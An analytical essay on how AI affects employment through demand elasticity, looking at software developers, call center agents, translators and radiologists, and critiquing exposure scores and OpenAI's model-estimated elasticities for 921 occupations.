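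Much software, like steel, is also an input to other products. Where it is a small part of a product's cost, making it cheaper hardly raises that product's sales. Strongly elastic demand for software would have to come mainly from firms using it to replace other things, such as work that clerks still do by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor see a lot of room for this inside companies but less in consumer apps, which compete for limited attention. They cite a study in which AI tools led developers to publish more mobile apps, but people didn't spend more time using the apps.

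### Interest rates, taxes and AI investment

Demand for developers changed for several reasons in 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March, people shifted their spending back from online services to other things, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. A tax change also began requiring American firms to deduct research spending, including many developers' salaries, over several years instead of at once. Slower growth after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that AI reduced demand for developers.

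Crane and Soto partly address this problem by calculating how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of coders in its workforce. Higher interest rates, for example, might shrink a whole industry without changing that share. After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. By early 2026 that amounted to about 500,000 missing jobs, although Crane and Soto stress that many of the people who would have held them would have found other work.

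The result is suggestive but fragile. When Crane and Soto make their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lose statistical significance. The gap between actual and expected employment widened only in mid-2024, but a formal test detects a break in the trend in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The tax change may also have affected coders more than their colleagues. Firms that expect AI to replace developers may stop hiring before AI has raised productivity.

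Pay shows no comparable change. Crane and Soto find no break in coders' wages in 2022. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that average developer pay is up slightly, at about $148,000 a year.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the most convincing evidence that AI itself reduced hiring. The paper covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. When GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to large firms in January 2023, customers whose contracts came up for review early tended to buy it early. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so they should be unrelated to firms' hiring plans.

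A year after the review, hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting for theirs. Since the review led only about one in five firms to adopt Copilot, the implied drop at the firms that adopted it because of the review was 29 percent. These firms cut hiring mainly for junior coding jobs and did not lay off more people. The average firm employed 8,000 people and had hired only about 55 technical workers a quarter, so the number of technical workers did not measurably change. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to causes other than AI.

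AI has also raised demand for developers, because firms need people to build AI products. Crane and Soto doubt that this matters much. They estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ fewer than 15,000 people, and even six times that number would be less than 2 percent of American coders. But 90,000 jobs would be more than a fifth of the 400,000 developer jobs added since 2022, so the effect on job growth could be noticeable, even though many of these employees aren't developers.

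Job advertisements also suggest that AI has had some effect on demand for developers. Developer postings rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent of the increase in developer postings in the year to May 2026. Some of this demand would disappear if investment in AI slowed. Developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

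### More code, but little more software

A developer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily finish programs twice as fast. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using about 300 million records of work such as code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

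The study separates coding assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks largely on their own.

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to the code | +9% | +20% |
| Batches of code submitted for review | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change, at most +12% |
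| All employees | No clear change | No clear change, at most −2.9% |
| Engineers | No clear change | No clear change, at most −13.8% |

For assistants, only the increase in saved changes was statistically significant, while for agents the increases in all three coding measures were. Firms count a task as finished once the code is in use. Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a rise in output.

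Code review, in which a colleague normally reads new code before it goes into use, held back output at the firms that adopted agents. After adoption, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of the code back for changes. The agents had produced more code to review, some of it of lower quality.

Chen and Stratton's comparison depends on early and late adopters having been on similar paths beforehand. But in Raymond and Dillon's study, the firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring more people. If the same was true of Chen and Stratton's firms, their estimates could hide some job losses.

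These findings limit what developer employment so far can show about elasticity. In the formula, a is growth in finished software per developer, which excludes code still waiting for review. Suppose AI has raised a firm's finished software per developer by 5 percent. If wages are the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, employment would rise by 5 percent with an elasticity of 2 and fall by 2.5 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. A study that can rule out only engineering job losses above 13.8 percent can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

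Stable employment therefore doesn't show that demand for software is elastic, because AI may not have made finished software much cheaper yet. Bessen's national figures are compatible with this. If productivity grows by 6.0 percent a year instead of 3.9 percent, output per developer is only about 6 percent higher after three years. If AI removes the delay in reviewing, productivity could rise much faster, and employment would then depend far more on how demand responds. Crane and Soto add that demand is likely to respond more strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to think of new uses for cheap software.

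### Can people keep deciding and delivering?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary even when AI writes all the code. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a tested product that someone will answer for. They argue that AI has sped up execution, but that the other two parts require an understanding of customers, the business and the existing system, and that people have to remain accountable for the result. As evidence, they cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

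They infer that even instant, perfect execution would change little, but that depends on how much of developers' time execution takes. Studies they cite put coding at 9 to 61 percent of that time. If coding took no time and the rest of the job stayed the same, output per developer would rise by 10 percent at the low end and 156 percent at the high end. At the high end, firms would need more than two and a half times as much software to keep all their developers.

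AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they have to make many small design decisions, run tests and fix what fails, so they do some of the deciding and delivering too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more decisions as it improves, but they argue that once everyone can delegate a decision, it no longer gives a firm an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. That has often happened in software. But the argument is hard to disprove, because any decision that AI takes over no longer counts as work that resists automation.

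Their case for delivery partly depends on the limits of current AI. They say that capability isn't what keeps people in this part of the work, yet they also say that shipping important code without fully testing and understanding it would be reckless because AI is so unreliable. Better agents would weaken that reason. Researchers studying the gap between code and releases do expect improved AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

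One company has already automated much of its code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that told its developers to use AI to double their output. Each reviewer then handled roughly twice as many code changes, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes. The evidence comes from only one firm, and some faults take years to appear, but it suggests that review is less resistant to automation than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

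Accountability is a stronger reason to expect some human work to remain, since laws can require a person to answer for software however good AI becomes. But accountability doesn't determine how many people firms need. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. A crane also lets one operator do the work of many laborers. If each engineer could supervise ten times as much software, demand for software would have to grow tenfold to keep the same number of engineers employed.

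### What satiation or full automation would look like

Satiation and full automation would both reduce developer employment, but they would affect output, spending and hours of work differently.

| | Satiation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| New and improved software | Grows little, even as it gets cheaper | Can keep growing fast |
| Total spending on software | Falls as the price falls | Can keep rising, with more of it going to AI and computing |
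| Developer hours for each additional release | Still needed | Close to zero |

Software output growth of 9.3 percent a year doesn't suggest that demand is satiated. But cotton sales also kept growing after demand had become inelastic, so a fall in customers' total spending on software would be an earlier warning than a fall in output.

In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers were spending more time on code written by agents, so full automation had not arrived there by early 2026. Even if it did arrive, the number of developers might fall slowly at first, because firms can stop hiring and wait for people to leave.

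Developer jobs could also disappear because people in other occupations use AI to make their own software, as telephone callers took over part of the operator's work when they began to dial. A lawyer might build a program to check contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this shift unlikely, noting that the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each raised similar hopes, yet professional programmers remained necessary. If it did happen, developer jobs would disappear from employment statistics while software output grew, just as under full automation. Researchers could distinguish the two by surveying lawyers, accountants and managers about how many hours they spend building software.

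## Customer service workers, translators and radiologists

For customer service workers, translators and radiologists, the effect of AI on employment depends heavily on who pays for the work and whether the buyer can do without a human. A company that can get software more cheaply may find new uses for it, but it has much less reason to want more calls from customers with complaints, however little each call costs to answer.

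### What AI does in a call center

Companies use AI both to help call center agents and to replace them. Software that suggests replies automates part of an agent's work, and chatbots can fully automate an inquiry by settling it without an agent.

The best-known study of such assistants, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covered more than 5,000 agents. The assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by more than 30 percent among less experienced agents, according to *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA. With a 15 percent gain, a company needs 15 percent more inquiries to keep all its agents busy. But the gains vary. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI help cut response times by about 12 percent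 in one of five groups of agents. In another group, it raised response times by about 9 percent, and more customers had to contact the company again within ten minutes.

Replacing the agent saves far more. A call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and will cost pennies with AI, according to *Where will call center workers go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post gives three reasons this hadn't happened yet: the technology wasn't good enough, many customers wanted to talk to a person, and a few companies that laid off their agents soon hired people back.

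### Why a company may not want more calls

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper calls to create jobs by leading companies to serve more customers and enter more markets (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). He calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient.

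For most support calls, lower costs probably won't raise demand enough to offset the labor saved. Suppose a shoe retailer gets one call for every ten orders, mostly about late parcels, and each call costs it $5. If AI lowers the cost to 50 cents, the retailer saves 45 cents an order, but it has no reason to want more calls about late parcels. Even if it passes on the whole saving, the price of a $60 pair of shoes falls by less than 1 percent. With a price elasticity of 2, the retailer sells about 1.5 percent more shoes and gets about 1.5 percent more calls. If the saving is all labor, each call takes 90 percent less labor. Customer service, like steel in a car, is too small a part of the product's cost for its price to matter much to the final buyer.

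Demand for calls isn't completely fixed, though. The retailer could shorten its queues, answer at night, offer more languages or make its phone number easier to find. Sales calls are different because each one can bring in revenue. But if AI handles the additional calls from start to finish, they create no work for agents. Slok's argument therefore holds only if calls are cheap and still require people.

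### Fewer jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

Global call center employment peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3 percent, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and has been getting steeper.

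In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT appeared and fell behind afterward, so a general slowdown in office hiring is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from other causes that began around the same time, but AI is a plausible cause, and large operators are openly trying to save money with it. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

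The Philippines has the world's largest call center workforce, and it is still growing. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that Philippine contact centers and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 percent, for a total of 1.68 million.

Both figures can be right. When an American company moves 100 jobs from Ohio to Manila, Philippine employment rises by 100 even if the total number of calls stays the same. Rogelberg puts monthly pay at about $243 to $1,948 in Philippine call centers and $2,866 in American ones, which gives companies a large incentive to move jobs. The Philippine figure also includes workers who process documents and never speak to customers. Revelio's estimates rely heavily on online professional profiles, which may miss some workers in poorer countries.

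Slok relies on Philippine employment, which he says nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. That number seems to cover the whole outsourcing industry, including IT services. More importantly, growth in one country can't show that companies want more calls overall.

Customer service representatives held 2.98 million jobs in the United States in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The Bureau projected that this number would fall by about 163,000, or 5 percent, by 2032.

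Companies have mostly reduced their customer service staff gradually, by not replacing people who leave, though Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service roles in 2025. Half of the service managers in a survey reported by Outsource Accelerator had paused hiring or planned to. Outsourcing companies told DMG Consulting that their clients had expected to need far fewer agents in 2026 and 2027, but that cuts on that scale weren't happening (*Will AI Help or Hurt Contact Center BPOs?*, 2026).

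Workers who do leave rarely move up. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

Philippine employment growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to AI. The industry has lowered its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, which still implies growth of about 4 percent a year. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious goal. He also warns that American proposals to discourage offshoring could lead clients to delay expanding before any new rule takes effect.

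### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Translators have competed with free automated tools for much longer than call center agents have. Google introduced its translation service in 2006 and released it as an app in 2010.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied how Google Translate affected translators' jobs by comparing 695 local labor markets in the United States. They measured use of the app by how often people in each area searched for it. They estimate that growth in translator employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each percentage-point increase in use. Areas that adopted the app quickly may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for effects where none should exist. Both checks supported the main result.

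Frey estimates that machine translation kept about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. If that number is comparable with the official count for 2023, there were about a quarter fewer translator jobs that year than there would have been otherwise.

The translation software company wxrks objects in *Is Google Translate replacing translators?* that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while companies buy most professional translation through long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but random error in a measure usually makes an effect look smaller and wouldn't by itself produce one. The objection would be stronger if heavy searching coincided with some other cause of weak demand for translators, but the instrumental variable should rule that out.

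Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* found no significant fall between 2015 and 2019 in job advertisements for translators in the European countries it studied.

### Cheaper words and lower pay

Many translation agencies now pay people to correct machine translations, work they call post-editing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a subtitling agency that paid $5 per minute of video for translation and cut the rate to $1.50 for post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. Agencies for legal, financial and academic texts cut their rates per word by about half. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) gives typical rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation.

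Prices have fallen in China too. The owner of a translation company told Huxiu, in *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), that high-end work paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017. Rates of 150 to 200 yuan are now common. These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because the 2017 rates are for high-end work and today's are for ordinary work.

Several of these figures are what agencies pay translators, not what clients pay agencies, so they don't show how much of the saving reached clients. A lower rate also doesn't mean that the work became proportionally easier. Translators told the Financial Times that careful post-editing is exhausting because they have to check the original and the machine translation side by side. Some experienced translators refuse to do it, and less skilled people take their place. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames the way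 agencies organize the work more than the technology, since translators on some platforms have no say in whether they get post-editing jobs.

### More translated text, less paid translation

Machine translation has greatly increased the amount of text that people can read in their own language. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) cites research finding that American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through eBay rose by 17 to 21 percent when the site began translating listings between English and Spanish in 2014. So there was large unmet demand for translation, but meeting it created no work for translators, since no seller would have paid one to put a listing for a used camera into Spanish.

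Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports from a Chinese industry survey that machines do nearly 30 percent of translation tasks entirely and that people post-edit machine output in about another 40 percent. Suppose that people translate the remaining 30 percent, that all tasks are the same size and that post-editing takes half as long as translating. The same amount of text then needs only half as much human work (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the volume of translation would have to double to keep everyone employed.

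The translation industry's output fell in 2025, though the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people working in translation rose by 0.9 percent, to 6.87 million, so average output per person fell.

Frey reports that the American translation industry's revenue grew 10 percent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the same period, so unless the revenue figures are already adjusted for inflation, real spending on translation fell while machine translation improved greatly.

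Freelance translators lost work and income soon after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) compared translators on an online job platform with similar freelancers in construction design, using 2,276 matched workers. After the release, translators completed 9.0 percent fewer jobs relative to the comparison group, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7 percent, so pay per job must have fallen by about 23 percent. The lower price did not attract enough new customers to increase the number of jobs. Other studies reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found losses, with the largest in high-volume and lower-quality work. According to the Financial Times, new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

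### Translators and interpreters in the official count

Official American statistics combine translators, who work with written text, with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Employment in the combined group rose from 68,200 in 2016 to 78,300 in 2023, according to reports by Slator, a news site for the language industry. It fell to 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. In 2018 the official forecast for 2026 was 80,300.

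Translators' pay has also fallen relative to that of other workers. The median interpreter or translator earned 25 percent more than the median American worker in 2016 and 18 percent more in 2025. The Financial Times finds that typical translators now earn less than the average for the whole economy. Both can be true because a few very high earners pull the economy-wide average well above the median. The official pay data leave out the self-employed, who hold 28 percent of the jobs and probably lost the most.

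Demand for interpreters may be hiding some of the job losses among translators in the employment figures. Hospitals and courts need someone who can respond on the spot, and most states require court interpreters to be certified. No comparable rule covers product manuals, so publishers can use machine translations unedited. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are now dropping post-editing. The Bureau still projects that employment will grow 2 percent by 2035, partly because it thinks computers can't match human translators in most cases. But buyers don't need human quality if a cheaper machine translation is good enough.

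### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to a longer version of the quote in Inside Story.

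Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted by Rogelberg. The American population grew by about 6 percent in the same period, so the number of radiologists per person hardly rose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that they earned $571,000 on average in 2025. CCIA cites the Mayo Clinic, whose radiology staff grew from about 260 to more than 400, but that increase is over five times the national growth rate.

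There are not enough radiologists. CCIA reports that patients at some facilities wait months for imaging. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, only 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6 percent of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the country would now be missing roughly five classes, or more than 5,000 radiologists.

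Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly, looked too narrowly at image analysis and got the timing wrong. He now expects radiologists and AI to work together. The economist Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke in 2016, found his prediction about image analysis compelling but not his conclusion about training. Gans argued that the profession's future depends on whether radiologists are the best people to exercise the judgment that remains, or other specialists could take it over.

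### Why scans have increased

AI has so far saved radiologists little time. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* reports that roughly 60 percent of the AI models American regulators have approved for radiology look for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these uses make up only a small fraction of all imaging. It also quotes the radiologist Ben White, who argues that the Jevons paradox doesn't apply here because interpreting scans has not become noticeably more efficient.

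If he is right, we can learn almost nothing from radiologists' jobs about how demand responds to price. In the formula a × (f × s × ε − 1) + d, productivity growth (a) is close to zero, so employment follows the demand shift (d) whatever the elasticity. *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026) attributes the growing demand for scans to an aging population and rising cancer rates. The number of Americans aged 65 and over grew by about a quarter between 2016 and 2024, much faster than the number of radiologists.

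Faster scanners have also created work for radiologists, because hospitals can do more scans a day and each one needs a radiologist to read it. Cheap machine-spun yarn once created work for handloom weavers in a similar way.

### Licensing, liability and insurance

In the United States, a licensed doctor normally has to sign the official reading of a scan. This prevents full automation even where a machine reads some images better than people do. Licensing also limits how quickly the profession can grow, because new radiologists need training places. When demand rises faster than the number of radiologists, their pay goes up and patients wait longer.

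Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a person involved. If a scan shows a tumor and nobody reports it, the patient can sue the doctor and the hospital. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that AI makes some mistakes no human would, even when it is more reliable on average. A radiologist therefore has to judge each of its decisions, which takes time, much as post-editing does for translators.

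As with software, though, requiring an accountable person doesn't determine how many people are needed. If AI lets one doctor responsibly sign twice as many readings, hospitals need half as many doctors for the same number of scans.

Insurance weakens the price response that might make up for this. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, sets its own fees, and private insurers negotiate theirs. If AI halves the time a reading takes, the price doesn't fall at first, because the radiology practice keeps the saving until the fee is cut.

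Even a lower fee may save the patient little or nothing. A patient who owes a fixed $50 per scan still owes $50, and one who pays a fifth of the bill saves only $20 if it falls from $500 to $400. Doctors order most scans, and they seldom base the decision on price. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s, put the price elasticity of demand for medical care at only about 0.2.

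Insurance raises demand for scans by covering patients who could not otherwise afford them. When an insurer starts to cover a new kind of cancer screening, radiologists get more work even though the price has not fallen.

The radiologist's fee is also only part of the cost of a scan, which includes the scanner and the technicians. If the fee is a third of the total, the price elasticity of demand for scans would have to exceed 3 for cheaper readings to create jobs, even if the full saving were passed on in the price.

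### Which conditions each occupation meets

| Condition | Customer service | Translators | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional unit needs human work | Only calls AI can't settle | Often not, except where rules or quality demand it | Yes |
| Buyers pay less | Yes, where AI handles the call | Yes, often by half or more | No clear sign |
| Workers' pay is a large part of the cost | Of a call, yes, but not of the product behind it | Yes | Only part of the cost of a scan |
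| Many wants unmet because of price | Few | Many, but machines can meet most of them | Few among insured patients |
| Nothing replaces the product | Fails, because of chatbots and self-service | Fails, because of raw machine translation | Met so far |

Translators come closest to meeting the conditions on price and unmet demand, but they have still lost work because buyers can get the extra translations without them. Customer service workers have the same problem, and their employers never wanted many more calls.

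Radiologists meet the conditions that keep a person involved, but not the ones that would let cheaper work create jobs. Their jobs are therefore safe mainly while demand for scans grows faster than the number each radiologist can read. If AI doubled that number over ten years, it would grow by about 7 percent a year, and an aging population alone is unlikely to raise demand that fast.

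## Demand and hiring across AI-exposed occupations

Economists have scored nearly every occupation for AI exposure, which measures how many of its tasks AI can do or speed up. But hardly anyone has measured how much more of each occupation's work customers would buy at a lower price. Without those estimates, a high score shows where AI could save labor but not whether employment will rise or fall.

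### Exposure without elasticities

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes. By that measure, AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of roughly 19 percent. Eloundou and her coauthors never claimed that 80 percent of a job will disappear if it is 80 percent exposed, though Imas points out that people often interpret the scores that way.

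Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that an AI exposure score alone can't predict even whether employment will rise or fall, because that also depends on the price elasticity of demand for the product and on how many tasks make up the job. A long-haul truck driver has a lower score than a management consultant but may be at greater risk, because driving is nearly the whole job. A consultant also talks to clients and coordinates a team, and has more time for both if AI drafts the slides.

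Exposure scores are a poor guide to productivity too. Imas describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and a worker does a task better with more time. Suppose a job has four tasks, each done with a quality of 1. If a machine takes over one of them at quality θ, the worker has a third more time for each of the others, and

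output = θ × (4/3)³ ≈ 2.4θ

Output more than doubles when the machine is as good as the worker (θ = 1), even though the exposure score is only 25 percent. If automation only cut the worker's time per unit by a quarter, output would rise by a third. The model is extreme, since few tasks get a third better with a third more time. But if it is even partly right, output could rise by very different amounts in two jobs with the same exposure score.

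The magazine The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time. The most important data for his argument would be the price and quantity of what each occupation produces, which economists could use to estimate elasticities for bookkeeping or legal advice. Supermarkets already have such data because their scanners record every sale.

Data on prices and quantities alone may not be enough to show how buyers respond to price, because shops often change prices when they expect demand to change. In *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2026) find that elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes differ from those measured in experiments. One reviewer doubts the experimental figures, because they imply that shops are passing up profits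 far larger than their actual margins. Demand for legal advice would be even harder to estimate, because two clients rarely buy the same thing.

### OpenAI's estimates for 921 occupations

In OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a profile of each of 921 occupations and had it identify what the occupation produces. The model then estimated how much more of that product customers would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent.

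Richmond sorted occupations into four groups using these elasticities, the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and a measure of "human necessity", meaning whether a job needs a person because of the law, a personal relationship or physical work.

| Group | Share of jobs | What puts a job there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too weak a demand response | Some administrative jobs |
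| Will reorganize | 24% | High exposure, a person still necessary, too weak a demand response | Lawyers, if each can handle many more cases |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure and a strong enough demand response | Software developers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in the near term, usually because exposure is low | Food preparation and serving |

OpenAI estimates that the three highly exposed groups make up 54 percent of all jobs, but the group that could grow makes up only 12 percent. Demand would therefore respond strongly enough for employment to grow in fewer than a quarter of highly exposed jobs.

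Richmond also finds almost no correlation between exposure and the estimated elasticity of demand. If the estimates are accurate, this supports Imas, because a high exposure score would not help predict whether employment will rise or fall. But if the estimates were no better than random guesses, they would also show no correlation with exposure.

### Testing the estimates

The elasticities are a model's judgments rather than measurements, and Richmond calls them the least directly observed part of the framework. The model's instructions were to keep elasticity close to zero where emergencies, public budgets or insurance determine how much people buy, and to raise it where lower prices would bring in new customers. An inelastic estimate for firefighters therefore mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions.

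The description of the method is inconsistent in places. The main text describes the estimates as the response of demand for workers, but according to the appendix, the model had to consider only demand for the product. The appendix also names a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Richmond lists home health aides among the occupations with the least elastic demand, yet gives them an elasticity of 0.8, about twice the figure for teachers.

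One of the checks against published research compares two different quantities. Richmond sets the model's estimates for teachers, 0.3 to 0.45, beside an estimate of 0.72 from Wisconsin. The Wisconsin figure appears to be an elasticity of demand for workers, meaning how many more teachers schools hire when teachers become cheaper. In the standard formula, which goes back to Marshall's analysis, the two are related by

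elasticity of demand for workers = s × ε + (1 − s) × σ

where s is labor's share of cost, ε is the price elasticity of demand for the product and σ measures how easily employers can substitute between workers and other inputs. Suppose teachers' pay is 60 percent of the cost of schooling. An ε of 0.4 and a σ of 1.2 then give 0.72, but so do an ε of 1.2 and a σ of zero. The Wisconsin figure is therefore compatible with demand for schooling that is inelastic, as the model judged, or elastic.

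The question put to the model also starts from a lower price, so it covers only ε in the formula f × s × ε − 1 and skips two other conditions for job growth, pass-through (f) and pay's share of the product's cost (s). Even at an elasticity of 1.8, the top of the scale on Richmond's chart, and with full pass-through, an occupation's pay would have to exceed about 56 percent of the product's cost before cheaper work added jobs. Many occupations, such as payroll clerks, also have no product that customers buy separately, so it is unclear which price is supposed to have fallen.

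Richmond checks the groups against work-related use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Use covered 23.8 percent of working time in the jobs at high automation risk, 22.7 percent in the jobs that could grow, and 6.4 percent in those with less immediate change. Because use was almost the same in the first two groups, the check supports the exposure scores but not the elasticities, which separate growing jobs from shrinking ones.

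Unemployment didn't follow the predicted pattern either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three highly exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group expected to change least. This could just mean that AI had not yet had much effect.

Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argues that researchers should base exposure scores on evidence of what AI can do, not on a model's judgment alone. The argument applies even more strongly to demand elasticities, because researchers can test whether AI does a task but can check a guess about demand only by watching what happens when a price changes. For now, the framework is best read as a list of hypotheses about which prices to watch.

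### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so its employment grew faster than the national workforce.

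Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the totals hardly changed because fewer than one in ten workers in the sample are aged 22 to 25.

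The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers in these occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than other young workers. Base pay changed little.

Weak demand for an occupation's product might affect young workers first, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. But how people use AI also seems to matter. Using data on requests to Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate uses that do a task for the person from uses that help the person do it. For each standard deviation increase in uses that do the task, young workers' employment grew by about 10 percentage points less, and this association weakened steadily with age. More use of AI for help was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. AI may be replacing beginners' textbook knowledge more readily than the judgment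 people gain from experience. If so, the gap between younger and older workers reflects both which tasks AI does and how much customers buy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptive facts and not estimates of what AI caused. Their main doubts are about education, earlier trends and how well the sample represents the country:

- Comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, young workers' employment grew by about 18 percentage points less. After an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap is 9 points and only marginally significant. The adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach, or it may remove a separate problem affecting graduates.

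- Exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and then fell back. Of the 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.

- In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and could be zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and public administration.

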